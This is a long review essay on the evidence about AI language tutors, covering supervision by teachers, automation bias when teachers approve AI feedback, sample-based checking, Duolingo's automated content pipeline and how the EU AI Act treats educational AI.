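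Using a checker from another company may not help much, because different models often have the same weaknesses. Labib and colleagues combined GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3 by majority vote and found no significant gain over their specially trained GPT-4o alone. Across 54 types of error, the correction rates of the trained GPT-4o and Llama had a rank correlation of 0.947, so the two models did well and badly on nearly the same types. The lack of improvement from voting suggests that they often failed on the same sentences too, though the correlation alone doesn't show this.

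Voting among several answers from one model has a related limit. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* found that voting removes needless changes, but a majority vote can't add a correction that most of the answers lack. When Chang and colleagues combined four criticisms by vote instead of using one, precision rose from 47.6% to 54.8%, but recall fell from 42.2% to 40.0%.

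The errors a checker can find also depend on what it can compare the answer with. *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025) distinguishes feedback that misreads the student's work, feedback that contradicts itself and feedback that is factually false. A second model can check for misreadings if it has the learner's sentence, and for contradictions if it has the whole conversation. To catch a false rule about *estar*, it needs the right rule, either from its training or from a grammar book in its input. Retrieval and checking could therefore work well together, but none of these studies tested the combination on a language tutor's explanations.

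### Is a teacher's prompt a form of supervision?

Šekrst and Kovačić call their detailed prompt "teacher expertise encoded as text". The instructor who wrote it knew the subject, the topic and the expected style. Šekrst and Kovačić argue that this knowledge determined whether the feedback was good enough. They say the prompt mattered more than the choice of model, but by their own counts the two effects were equal. The prompt added 13 terms to GPT-4o's score, and the best and worst models in the main comparison were 13 terms apart.

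A company could argue that it can write such a prompt once for everyone. An instruction to replace everyday phrases with technical terms would suit law or nursing as well as food science, and learners could pick their course and topic from a menu. The experiment can't settle this, because Šekrst and Kovačić tested that instruction only in prompts that also named the course and topic. If the instruction had worked nearly as well alone, most of the benefit would not have depended on knowing the particular class.

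Older tutoring programs divided the work in a similar way. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues describe how specialists designed the teaching method once for a whole subject, and teachers or subject experts then wrote a script for each topic. Each hour of student interaction took experts more than 100 hours to script. For mathematics, Pal Chowdhury and colleagues had an LLM write the scripts instead. In one version, it wrote all its replies in advance, so people could check them before a student used the program.

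A language company could do the same for common topics such as *ser* and *estar*. Experts would approve a set of explanations once, and the tutor would show those instead of composing new ones. This is probably the best case for replacing a teacher's checking, since the tutor could not add a false statement to an approved text. But the designers would have to foresee what learners will ask. Prewritten replies may also ignore what the learner has just said, and the software could still choose the wrong one.

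Kim's prompt would be harder for a company to replace. It named that week's grammar, limited the vocabulary to lessons the class had finished, and let certain errors go uncorrected. A publisher could supply much of this for classes that use its textbook, but it wouldn't know that one class had skipped a lesson or that half the students were confusing two endings.

A prompt covers only the problems its writer expected, and the model may not follow it. In the trial by Riahi and colleagues, about 30% of chatbot replies didn't match the teachers' rules. Kim's instructions set out four separate steps, but Kim learned from the transcripts that the chatbot had merged some of them. Writing a prompt is therefore closer to preparing a lesson than to supervising one. A teacher who wrote Kim's prompt but never read the conversations wouldn't know that the chatbot had praised a student for replacing *jinjja*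 with an easier word.

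## What does a supervising teacher add, and what does supervision miss?

A teacher can prepare an AI tutor before a lesson, help learners while they use it, and check its messages before or after learners read them. Learners have done well in several trials with this kind of supervision. But when researchers recorded what supervisors changed, they found mostly edits to the length, pace and tone of the AI's messages. There is little evidence on how many false explanations supervisors catch. Most of the trials had no group that used the same tutor without a teacher, so they can't show how much the teacher contributed.

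### Preparing materials and tests

Besides writing the tutor's instructions, which made a large difference in the food science test, a teacher usually chooses the exercises and tests. Šekrst and Kovačić examined the value of this work by comparing a multiple-choice test written by GPT-5 with one written by the course instructor. Both covered lycopene and were for second-year biotechnology students who had just had the same lesson. GPT-5's test required students to recognise terms they had recently seen. The instructor's test also required them to apply the terms, for example by picking *lipophilic* as the relevant property in a question about transport across membranes.

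| Test written by | Students | Average score out of 15 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55 | 13.96 | 264 seconds |
| Instructor | 43 | 13.39 | 328 seconds |

Students scored about the same on both tests but spent 24% longer on the instructor's. Šekrst and Kovačić think the extra time reflects deeper thinking, which should help students remember the terms.

This is weak evidence about learning. Students chose whether to take each test, so the two groups may have differed in speed or interest. Longer questions would also take more time to read, even if they didn't make anyone think harder. Šekrst and Kovačić acknowledge that time is not direct evidence of learning, and they did not test the students again later. A better experiment would randomly assign students to the tests and check a few weeks later how many terms each group could still use.

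A much larger experiment suggests that teachers don't always improve on what AI gives them. *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (Barshay, 2026) describes a trial with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils in a chain of private schools in Turkey. For ten weeks in spring 2025, randomly chosen teachers could use a ChatGPT-based assistant adapted to the national curriculum. They used it mainly to write lecture notes, assignments and exams.

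Sungu, Lira and Duckworth, in *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, found that this lowered pupils' motivation by 0.11 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. Average exam results did not change, but they fell for pupils of weaker teachers, meaning those whose classes had lower marks before the trial. Kirschner, in *Efficient ≠ Good*, puts that fall in exam results at 0.129 standard deviations.

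The trial tests the assumption that a teacher will improve an AI's draft, but it doesn't measure supervision of a tutor, because these teachers weren't supervising one. According to Kirschner, the median conversation with the assistant had only two prompts from the teacher, which leaves little room for revision. Sungu told Barshay that stronger teachers may treat the AI's output as a first draft while weaker ones use it as it is. This is a guess, because the researchers did not observe lessons or analyse the materials. Teachers in the comparison group could also use other AI tools.

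Aniefuna (2026), in *What Happens When AI Suggests Minecraft for a Lesson on Circles?*, describes a study of seven mathematics teachers who used ChatGPT to fit problems to their pupils' interests. The AI once suggested Minecraft, a game whose world is made of square blocks, for a lesson on circles. The teachers decided what went into their lessons, but they spent extra time adapting the AI's suggestions.

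### Guiding learners in class: the Nigerian trial

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a World Bank trial in Benin City, Nigeria, in which pupils practised English with an AI tutor while a teacher was in the room. The researchers invited first-year senior secondary pupils, typically aged 15, at nine public schools to sign up for an after-school programme. They randomly assigned 657 volunteers to the programme and 671 to a control group that had only normal lessons. The programme ran two 90-minute sessions a week for six weeks in June and July 2024. Pupils worked in pairs at a computer with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on the now outdated GPT-4.

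The teachers had three days of training, which covered the risk of hallucinations. They began each session with a topic from the English curriculum and a prepared prompt, which told Copilot to act as a tutor and not simply give answers. The pairs then chatted freely with Copilot while the teacher walked round and kept them on task. The World Bank adds on its blog that teachers made sure pupils understood the feedback. At the end, the pupils discussed what they had learned and what had gone wrong.

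On the English part of the final test, the programme group scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than the control group, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. The better-known figure of 0.31 is for the whole test, which also had questions on AI and digital skills. The programme group also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the school's own English exam, which covered the whole year. This makes it less likely that the programme only prepared pupils for the researchers' test.

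De Simone and colleagues equate the gain in English with one and a half years of ordinary schooling in Nigeria. This implies that pupils there normally gain about 0.16 standard deviations a year, so the same gain would equal much less schooling in a country where pupils progress faster.

Only 64% of the programme group and 50% of the control group took the final test. The effect remained positive when the researchers adjusted for the missing results in two ways, but it depended heavily on one large school. Without that school, the effect on the whole test fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

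The trial can't separate the teacher's contribution from the tutor's. Pupils in the programme had up to 18 extra hours of English, a chatbot, carefully written prompts, a partner and a teacher, and the control group had none of these. De Simone and colleagues doubt that extra time with a teacher explains the result, because tutoring tends to have little effect unless it is one-to-one or in small groups. Even if they are right, pupils might have learned just as much from Copilot and the prompts without a teacher.

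De Simone and colleagues suggest adding more groups to future trials, including one in which teachers tutor pupils one-to-one without technology. To measure the effect of supervision, researchers would need a group that used the same tutor and prompts for the same number of hours without a teacher's guidance. They would also need to read the conversations. The study doesn't report how many of Copilot's explanations were wrong or how many of those the teachers noticed.

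### Approving every message

The closest form of supervision is to read each message before the learner does. Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, a British mathematics platform, tried this with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five secondary schools in May and June 2025 (*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, 2025). When pupils got a question wrong, some received a prewritten hint, and others had a text chat with either a human tutor or LearnLM, a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash trained for teaching. A human tutor approved, edited or replaced each LearnLM message before the pupil saw it.

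| Help after a mistake | Right on second try | First question of next topic right |
|---|---|---|
| Prewritten hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a supervising tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

Supervised LearnLM did at least as well as the human tutors in this sample. Its lead of 5.5 percentage points on the next topic is uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The same tutors worked in both kinds of chat, and some said they had learned new ways of questioning pupils from LearnLM, which could have narrowed the gap.

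The 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. The share rises to 76.4% if it includes drafts in which they changed only a character or two, often an emoji. The most common reason for editing was pacing, which accounted for 44.3% of edits. LearnLM tended to keep asking pupils to explain their reasoning after they had solved the problem and wanted to move on. Another 19.5% of edits changed the tone or added a personal touch, such as greeting a pupil the tutor had helped before.

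Google and Eedi found factual errors in five drafts, or about 0.1%, by reviewing the messages that tutors had edited or rewritten. This review would have missed any error that a tutor overlooked and approved, so the true rate could be higher. The trial also doesn't show what share of errors the tutors caught.

The result also may not carry over to languages. LearnLM received the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an expert explanation of the likely misconception, so it had little opportunity to invent a rule. A language tutor in free conversation rarely has such help. As in the Nigerian study, no group used the AI unsupervised. LearnLM made few errors, so such a group might have received mostly accurate mathematics, but nobody would have been there to stop the questions when pupils became frustrated.

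### Combining a teacher's feedback with an AI's

Teachers can take more time over essays, because students don't expect an answer within seconds. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of giving feedback on essays in an American economics course with 354 students. For one of two essays, each student received comments from a teaching assistant working alone. For the other, the assistant also saw suggestions from GPT-4o and could use, edit or ignore them.

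With GPT-4o's suggestions, assistants wrote longer comments (an average of 286 words per essay, up from 157), and students revised their essays better, by half a standard deviation. But the two groups did about equally well on a later test of the economics. GPT-4o also scored the essays, using the same criteria it had used to write its suggestions, so the scores may favour the essays it helped with. The later test is the safer measure of learning because people marked it without knowing which feedback a student had received.

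The assistants told the researchers that the suggestions helped them spot gaps they had overlooked. A supervising language teacher might benefit in the same way. The trial didn't measure the benefit of having a supervisor, because it compared assistants using AI with assistants alone. But Lu and colleagues cite two studies in which middle-school pupils learned more mathematics from people and AI together than from AI alone.

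Two experiments with English learners' essays compared feedback from a teacher, from an AI and from both. *Comparing teacher E-feedback, AI feedback, and hybrid feedback in enhancing EFL writing* (Khojasteh, Soori and Javed, 2025) found that students who received both improved most overall, including in grammatical accuracy, while AI feedback helped most with vocabulary. *Evaluating Teacher, AI, and Hybrid Feedback in English Language Learning*, an experiment with 1,267 university students in Hong Kong, found instead that human feedback raised essay scores the most.

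AI feedback alone did not produce the largest overall gain in either experiment. This is some of the most direct evidence that a teacher adds something in language learning, but it doesn't show that the teachers removed the AI's mistakes. Students with a teacher may have gained more because the comments suited them better or because they took a person's comments more seriously. Students with combined feedback may have gained more simply because they received more feedback.

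### Do supervisors read what they approve?

A supervisor who trusts the AI may approve a message without checking it properly. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it.

Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback*, examined 1,349 comments that GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 had drafted for teachers on the Tutoria platform. The comments were feedback on students' short answers, mainly in chemistry and computer science. The 117 teachers sent 77.8% of the drafts unchanged. About half the teachers never edited one, while the most active tenth revised roughly two-thirds of theirs.

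When these teachers edited a draft, they usually made it shorter, cutting the average length from 48 words to 41. Sometimes they disagreed with the AI's verdict. One draft began by congratulating the student, and the teacher replaced it with "That's a very generic and incomplete answer."

A high approval rate can mean that the drafts are good or that nobody is reading them closely. Borchers and colleagues warn against treating approval as agreement or trust, since teachers may just be short of time. On Tutoria, teachers also marked each answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect before the AI wrote its comment, so they had already done some of the checking and the AI was less likely to praise a wrong answer.

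Researchers have to know where the mistakes are to find out whether supervisors notice them, as in the Stevens experiment with learners. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. People were less likely to fix a wrong suggestion if fixing it took extra effort, or if they had a more favourable view of AI. They weren't teachers, but many feedback tools also make correcting a message more work than approving it, since approval takes one click and a correction has to be typed.

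Software can make approval less automatic. In the essay trial by Lu and colleagues, the boxes for the final comment and score started empty, so assistants had to add each comment themselves. Even so, their final verdicts on whether an essay met a criterion matched the AI's 88.7% of the time. A separate expert who rated 60 essays by hand agreed with GPT-4o on 84.6% of the criteria. The difference is small and the essays were not the same, but automation bias would make the assistants agree with the AI more often.

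Not every teacher defers to the AI. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work (2025)* reports that teachers on one grading platform edited the feedback, clarified grades and did not treat the AI's output as final. The teachers in Brazil also varied, and some changed most of their drafts. A school or law can require a person to approve each message, but that alone doesn't determine how carefully the person reads it.

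### How well do teachers correct writing?

Teachers make mistakes too. Lee (2003), in *How Do Hong Kong English Teachers Correct Errors in Writing?*, asked 58 secondary teachers to mark the same 181-word letter by a pupil. Lee and three other teacher educators had agreed that it contained 19 errors, most of them easy to correct. The 39 teachers who tried to mark everything produced this feedback:

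| Feedback | Share |
|---|---|
| Accurate | 57% |
| Unnecessary | 40% |
| Inaccurate | 3% |

These teachers also missed about four of the 19 errors on average. The other 19 teachers marked selectively, and their feedback was about as accurate.

Most of the unnecessary feedback may have been harmless, because Lee's category includes improvements in style, but it also includes false corrections. Eight teachers changed "causing damage" to "causing damages", and six marked a tense error in a correct sentence. In "there have many dirty things", ten teachers replaced "have" with "are". The letter was in the past tense and needed "were", so a pupil who copied the correction would still have had the wrong tense.

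These results resemble those for current models. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was simply asked to fix all errors, 53% of its changes matched the experts' corrections. This doesn't show that the teachers and Gemini are equally good, because the texts and the marking differed. Most of Lee's teachers also had less than five years' experience, and they were marking a stranger's work. But the comparison is a reason to doubt that a teacher's correction is automatically the right standard for judging a tutor.

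Checking a correction may be easier than making one. A teacher who would not have noticed the word "damage" may still stop to think when a tutor proposes changing it to "damages". But a teacher who believes that "damages" is right will approve the false correction, so supervision works best when the teacher and the tutor make different mistakes.

Teachers also disagree with one another. In the L2-Bench validation, practitioners judging the same answers agreed only a little more than chance would predict. Lu and colleagues found that assistants' scores varied less when the assistants saw AI suggestions. More consistent marking is fairer to students, but if every assistant follows the same suggestion, they will all repeat its mistakes.

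The problem is greater for teachers who are not fluent in the language they teach. A Spanish teacher at B1 level can tell when an explanation is too long for beginners or a pupil has stopped trying, but may not recognise a false rule about the subjunctive, especially if it is well written. None of these trials compared fluent and less fluent supervisors. The Turkish result is a reason for concern because AI did most harm where the teaching was already weaker, though the researchers identified weaker teachers by their pupils' marks, not their knowledge of the subject.

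Such a teacher can still notice contradictions by reading pupils' conversations with the tutor. If it tells one pupil that *soy cansado* is wrong and another that it is fine, the teacher can look up the rule in the textbook or ask a colleague. An explanation that is wrong in the same way every time would be harder to spot.

### How much can one teacher check?

Suppose 30 learners each receive 20 corrections with explanations during a lesson. A teacher who spent ten seconds reading each of these 600 items would need 100 minutes, which is longer than most lessons.

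Ten seconds per item is also an optimistic estimate. The expert who rated essays for Lu and colleagues took more than 13 hours to make 2,100 judgements, or about 22 seconds each. At that speed, 600 items would take over three and a half hours. The expert had to find the relevant passage in an essay, which a teacher reading single corrections wouldn't have to do. But a teacher who was unsure of a rule could easily spend several minutes looking it up in a grammar book.

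A teacher can save time by reading a random sample of the items. Suppose the tutor misexplains *estar* in 5% of them, or 30 out of 600. The chance that a sample of n items contains at least one of these errors is roughly 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or about 95% for a sample of 60. The table assumes that the teacher recognises the error on reading it.

| Items read | Time at ten seconds each | Chance of seeing the fault | Faulty items left unread, on average |
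|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 minutes | 64% | 29 |
| 60 | 10 minutes | 95% | 27 |
| 200 | 33 minutes | over 99% | 20 |
| 600 | 100 minutes | 100% | 0 |

The teacher will very probably discover in ten minutes that the tutor has a problem with *estar*. But on average the sample contains only three of the 30 wrong explanations. The learners who received the other 27 will go on believing them unless the teacher does more, such as searching all the conversations for *estar* or explaining the rule to the whole class.

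Checking a sample works for faults that keep recurring. If the tutor gives one learner the wrong gender for a rare noun, a sample of 60 has only a 10% chance of including that item, and the teacher has no pattern to use in finding other isolated errors. A fault in 1% of the items has about a 45% chance of appearing in the sample at least once.

The teacher's own knowledge also matters. A teacher who recognises the false rule only half the time has a 78% chance of noticing it in the sample of 60. Even after reading all 600 items, that teacher would miss about 15 of the 30 wrong explanations.

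How the teacher picks the sample also matters. Reading three whole conversations is convenient and also gives 60 items. But if all 30 faulty explanations are in three learners' conversations, ten in each, the teacher has only a 28% chance of picking at least one of them. Taking two random items from each of the 30 learners raises the chance of seeing the fault to about 99%. Whole conversations are still better for spotting contradictions and drift, so a teacher might read one in full and sample the rest.

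Software could also direct the teacher to the items most likely to need attention. Borchers and colleagues trained programs to predict from the text alone which drafts teachers would edit. Given one draft that a teacher edited and one that a teacher left alone, the best program ranked the edited one higher about 75% of the time, though the true figure could be as low as 54%, and guessing would score 50%. Because the program learned to predict edits, and most edits shortened the text, it might never rank a short, confidently worded but false explanation of *estar* at the top of its list.

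### What teachers ask of these tools

So far, teachers have asked for improvements to the learner's conversation more than for help with their own checking. For *How to Align Large Language Models for Teaching English?*, Park, Bae and colleagues (2024) interviewed three Korean teachers who had tried a prototype chatbot for English conversation. The teachers wanted it to correct errors without interrupting the flow, let learners choose the feedback they received, and screen out harmful content. They also wanted to customise its personality, because some of its replies seemed stereotyped and unnatural. Three teachers are too few to represent the profession, and the prototype used models from 2024 or earlier.

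Some of these features would make supervision harder unless the software also kept a detailed record. If learners can turn corrections off, the record should show when they did, so that a teacher who finds an uncorrected error in a transcript can tell whether the tutor missed it. The record should also include the learner's original sentence. Šekrst and Kovačić point out that the class loses the chance to discuss errors when an AI removes them before the teacher sees the text.

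They also want teachers to have access to the prompts, settings and model version used to produce the feedback. A teacher who finds a false explanation of *estar* could then check whether the class's instructions caused it, or whether the company had switched models since the last lesson.

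## What is the case for using a tutor without a teacher, and what do the rules say?

Many people study a language alone or in a class too large for individual correction, and without an AI tutor they would often get no feedback. In most trials so far, learners who practised with AI or received its feedback did better than those who didn't, but few of the trials measured whether the learning lasted. Official rules in Europe and Britain mostly concern assessment and children's safety, and leave adults free to practise with a chatbot on their own.

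### The argument from having no teacher

A private teacher charges by the hour, while an app usually costs the same however long the learner practises. Luis von Ahn, Duolingo's chief executive, grew up in Guatemala City, where his mother spent her spare money on his schooling. He told Javed (2026), in *Duolingo CEO Luis von Ahn on AI*, that he wants rich and poor people to be able to use the same system. Duolingo's conversation practice doesn't fully meet that aim, because it has mainly been for paying customers. Pulse 2.0 (2026) reports that most new subscribers to the paid Super plan now have access to Video Call.

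Even learners with a teacher may get little individual attention. In a 45-minute lesson with 30 pupils, a teacher who spent the whole time helping pupils one at a time could give each of them 90 seconds.

Some learners also prefer to make their mistakes in private. *Voice-Based Chatbots for English Speaking Practice in Multilingual Low-Resource Indian Schools* (2026) reports that several pupils wanted to use the chatbot at home. The trial lasted six days, with a researcher present at every session, so it can't show whether they would have spoken or learned more at home.

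The strongest argument is that a tutor can be wrong fairly often and still be better than nothing. Suppose that a correct explanation does a learner an amount of good b, a wrong one does an amount of harm h, and a share e of explanations are wrong. The average effect of an explanation is then

(1 − e) · b − e · h

This is positive when h/b is less than (1 − e)/e. The table shows how many times greater the harm from a wrong explanation would have to be than the benefit from a correct one before the learner would be better off without the tutor.

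| Share of explanations that are wrong | Break-even ratio of harm to good |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99 |
| 5% (GPT-5.4 in Preply's test) | 19 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 29% (GPT-4o on Chinese school exam sentences) | 2.4 |

Šekrst and Kovačić argue that a learner who receives a fluent, authoritative but false explanation is worse off than one who receives none. That may be true of a single explanation, but learners can't choose to receive only the correct ones. If 5% of explanations were false, a learner who gave up the tutor would lose 19 correct explanations for every false one avoided.

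The calculation assumes that correct explanations do some good. If learners copy the answers without thinking, as many of the students with GPT Base did in Türkiye, b could be close to zero. Learners without a teacher can also use materials that editors have checked, such as grammar books and graded readers. An hour with a chatbot may replace an hour with one of those.

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in the paper *Position* that LLMs can be good tutors in English education. They point out that large classes leave teachers little time for personal, immediate feedback. They suggest that LLMs could write exercises, simplify texts, assess learners' work, and act as tutors that keep track of a learner's recurring mistakes. Some of the team, including Ye, are affiliated with Squirrel Ai Learning, an education company, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

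But even Ye and colleagues don't recommend leaving learners alone with an AI tutor. They want LLMs to complement human tutors, teachers to help design the tools, and people to help check the output, because in education a hallucination could do "devastating harm". In an earlier version of the paper, they responded to critics who feared misleading answers and less human contact. They said AI should take over repetitive tasks so that teachers can concentrate on individual support and motivation. This is reasonable for a school, but it doesn't help a learner who has no teacher.

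### Does AI feedback beat no feedback?

In *Using LLMs to bring evidence-based feedback into the classroom*, Meyer, Jansen and colleagues (2024) had 459 upper secondary students of English as a foreign language write an argumentative essay and then revise it. One group received feedback from GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now long out of date, and the other received none. The feedback improved the revisions, with an effect size of d = 0.19.

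Cohen's d expresses the difference between two groups in units of how widely scores vary:

d = (average with feedback − average without feedback) / standard deviation

The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a score from the average. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.19 would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. A random student with feedback would outscore a random student without it about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the feedback had no effect. The effects on motivation (0.36) and positive emotions (0.34) were larger.

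The feedback helped, but only a little. The students revised the same essay GPT-3.5 had commented on, so the result doesn't show that they would write the next one better. Another limitation is that software scored the essays. Stronger models might produce a bigger improvement, but results vary across studies. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of LLM-Generated Feedback on Assessed Writing Outcomes*, a conference abstract from April 2026, calls the findings on second-language writing "fragmented and inconsistent" and gives no combined estimate of the effect.

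### Speaking practice

Newer trials have looked at conversation. *Generative AI Agents in Language Learning* (2025) reports a randomised experiment with 363 people practising spoken English. Unrestricted use of AI tools increased the variety of their vocabulary by 5.90%, and by 9.53% among those with below-average proficiency. The measure was the type-token ratio:

type-token ratio = number of different words / total number of words

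"I like my dog and my dog likes me" has nine words, seven of them different, so its ratio is 0.78. A learner who said *dig* instead of the second *dog* would score 0.89, because the ratio measures variety, not correctness. The ratio also tends to fall as people say more, so short answers can look richer than long ones.

*Generative AI and Oral Proficiency* (Mousazadeh, 2026) reports a much larger effect. For eight weeks, 380 Iranian learners at A2 or B1 level practised speaking English for half an hour three times a week. Half talked to ChatGPT, running on the now outdated GPT-4 Turbo, and half did the same tasks with another learner. Raters who didn't know which group a learner was in scored an interview before and after the eight weeks, from 0 to 20.

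The ChatGPT group improved more, with an effect size (d) of about 1.2, roughly six times that in the essay trial. But the paper's abstract reports average gains of 2.90 points with ChatGPT and 0.75 with a partner, while its results section reports 2.35 and 0.50. The size of the effect is doubtful because these figures are inconsistent and the learners were not randomly assigned.

These learners used ChatGPT through a custom app that gave them prepared tasks. In one, the learner played a shopkeeper in Isfahan while ChatGPT played a tourist asking the way. ChatGPT was then supposed to correct one mistake with a preposition. Learners in the other group practised with each other and probably couldn't correct each other's mistakes reliably. The trial therefore compares well-planned AI practice with practice between learners, which is a fair comparison for many classrooms but provides little evidence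 about unplanned use at home.

Some evidence also suggests that people can learn from an app without a teacher. *The effectiveness of app-based and classroom-based instruction on L2 learning and motivation* followed 337 Spanish speakers who studied English for 16 weeks, either with Duolingo or in a classroom. Both groups improved. The Duolingo learners did better on general proficiency and on recognising words, the classroom learners improved more in listening, and the two groups made similar gains in the words they could produce. The study tested a structured course, not an LLM's corrections, and different kinds of people may have chosen the app and the classroom.

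### Practice partner or teacher?

Several researchers support AI for conversation practice but want a person to do the teaching. *AI-assisted speaking instruction and English as a foreign language learners' oral accuracy* (Wang and Ganapathy, 2026) compared chatbot practice with conventional lessons at a Chinese vocational college. The chatbot group became significantly more fluent, but its gains in accuracy were not statistically significant. Wang and Ganapathy concluded that learners also need teaching that focuses on correct forms.

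*AI for English speaking practice* reached a similar conclusion with Vietnamese university students, whose speaking performance improved more with AI tools than their knowledge of the language did. Despite reporting such large gains, Mousazadeh also recommends ChatGPT as a supplement to human interaction, not a replacement.

This division of work fits what the tutors do well. A conversation partner has to understand the learner and keep them talking, and a partner that never explains grammar can't explain it wrongly. But learners may become fluent while repeating the same mistakes, which could then become permanent, as Kim warned about the Korean chatbot.

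Šekrst and Kovačić also object that nobody is accountable for an AI tutor's feedback. A student can ask a teacher why a correction was necessary, and the teacher can cite a rule or admit to being unsure. With a chatbot, the student doesn't even know what instructions shaped the answer. They consider this more serious than cheating. A student who copies an essay has avoided the exercise, but one who believes poor feedback on their own work has been misled while trying to learn.

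They want tutors to disclose what they haven't been set up to judge, such as specialist vocabulary. They also want universities that endorse these tools to hold the feedback to the same standards as human teaching. Someone who defends using a tutor alone could reply that a learner without a teacher has nobody to answer for their mistakes anyway. That is a good argument against requiring a teacher, but a company could still disclose its tutor's limits without one.

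Even so, Šekrst and Kovačić accept that teachers can let any current model correct common English grammar mistakes. Their objection is strongest for subtler errors and for explanations, where a learner most needs someone to ask.

### How Duolingo makes and checks its courses

Duolingo had 58.7 million daily users in 2026, according to Pulse 2.0. Most of them have no Duolingo teacher to ask, so the company has to check lessons before learners see them.

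People used to write the sentences and translations in Duolingo's courses, and software turned them into exercises. In an undated post about its first use of LLMs, the company said that a course designer now chose the theme, level and grammar, and the model wrote ten exercises. The designer then picked three and edited any that sounded unnatural. Duolingo promised that its Spanish teaching experts "always have the final say".

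In April 2025, von Ahn told staff that Duolingo would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could do. His memo, quoted in Willison (2025), praised replacing "a slow, manual content creation process" with an AI one. The next day the company launched 148 courses made with generative AI, mainly for beginners (The Decoder, *Duolingo says AI let it build more courses in one year*, 2025). A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that all AI content was created "under the direction and guidance of our learning experts".

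That guidance doesn't mean that an expert reads every sentence. In *How we used AI to speed up content production by 5X*, a post on Duolingo's blog, Cheong (2025) explained that writing the sentences by hand had taken about 600 hours per course, and that the company wanted to reduce manual editing and review. In the new system, AI generates sentences from lesson plans and then uses other prompts to check each one for grammar, logic and difficulty. Software selects the sentences that pass. One sentence failed because it described someone running up a fridge, and another because it used "participate" before learners had met the word.

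Duolingo has used this system to launch "fully automated sentences" in many of its Spanish courses. People still plan the lessons, write the checking prompts and prepare the examples used to test them, but they no longer necessarily approve the sentences the system produces.

Cheong's reason for relying on AI checkers is that AI is often better at judging whether a sentence follows a rule than at writing one that does. This is plausible for a beginner's sentence with a known level and word list. It is less convincing for explanations, since GPT-5.5 missed most of the faulty ones in Preply's test. Checking sentences one at a time can also miss problems in the course as a whole. Duolingo's system once produced a French course without the words for "and" or "or", although every sentence could have been correct. Cheong doesn't say whether any learner saw that course.

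Duolingo has since increased its pace, publishing 20,500 course units with AI in the first quarter of 2026, or about 230 a day, according to MarketBeat's *Duolingo Q1 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026).

### What is known about the quality?

Most of the public evidence consists of complaints. Ingebrigtsen's *Friends don’t make friends read AI-generated texts* (2025) found that the AI-written stories lacked the punchlines of the old ones and that the new AI voices were worse and less consistent. According to the Reynolds Center's *How Duolingo’s reaction to artificial intelligence illustrates the technology’s double-edged potential* (2026), some paying Duolingo users threatened to cancel, and one called the content "AI slop". Šekrst and Kovačić cite reports by users and linguists that cultural nuance and teaching accuracy declined after Duolingo replaced more than 100 contract writers and translators.

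These accounts show that some learners noticed a change, but not how many sentences are wrong. Users may also blame AI for problems that have other causes. Android Authority reported in July 2026 that learners of Italian, Japanese, German and Spanish had suddenly been sent back to basic words. This happened because the courses had been rearranged, a mistake people could have made without AI.

Duolingo has said different things about how using AI will affect quality. Pajiba quotes the company telling employees that it would rather "take occasional small hits on quality" than move slowly. A month after the memo, von Ahn wrote that AI would speed up the work "at the same or better level of quality", in a statement that Willison quotes. Outsiders could test that promise by having teachers mark a random sample of old and new lessons without telling them which were which.

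Duolingo has published more about whether people learn from Video Call. In one study, Japanese speakers who used it at least twice a day for a month improved more on a standardised English speaking test than those who took only regular lessons. In another, English speakers learning Spanish made greater gains in speaking and confidence with Video Call. The company's summary gives no sample sizes or effect sizes and doesn't mention random assignment. People who choose to call twice a day are probably keener than average, and the calls may have helped only by adding practice time.

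Duolingo offers beginners guided calls with Falstaff, a cartoon bear. Learners who made these calls scored higher on a speaking test than learners who made none, but Duolingo says the test included phrases they had practised with Falstaff. The result shows that rehearsing phrases helps people say them, which is a modest finding but a useful one for beginners.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates AI systems largely by their intended use and lists four uses in education as high-risk. The examples in the table do not come from the Act.

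| High-risk use | Possible example in language learning |
|---|---|
| Deciding admission or assigning people to institutions | An AI-marked English test that decides university admission |
| Evaluating learning outcomes, including to steer learning | A school tutor that grades pupils and chooses their next unit |
| Assessing the level of education a person will receive | A placement test that decides which course a student may enter |
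| Detecting forbidden behaviour during tests | Software that watches for cheating in an online exam |

A chatbot that only provides conversation practice is not on the list. An adult's use of one at home also falls outside the second category, which covers learning in educational and training institutions. A tutor used in class is harder to classify. It probably isn't evaluating learning outcomes in the Act's sense if it corrects *soy cansado* and continues the conversation, but it probably is if it estimates each pupil's CEFR level and sets their work accordingly.

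The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task and pose no significant risk. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, so a tutor that builds a record of each pupil's abilities may not qualify.

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them for these uses until 2 December 2027 at the latest. A school should check the amended timetable before relying on either date.

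Under those rules, a school that uses a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The supplier must design the system so that these people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The Act mentions automation bias as a danger they should keep in mind. A teacher might fill this role, but the Act does not require a teacher to read every correction.

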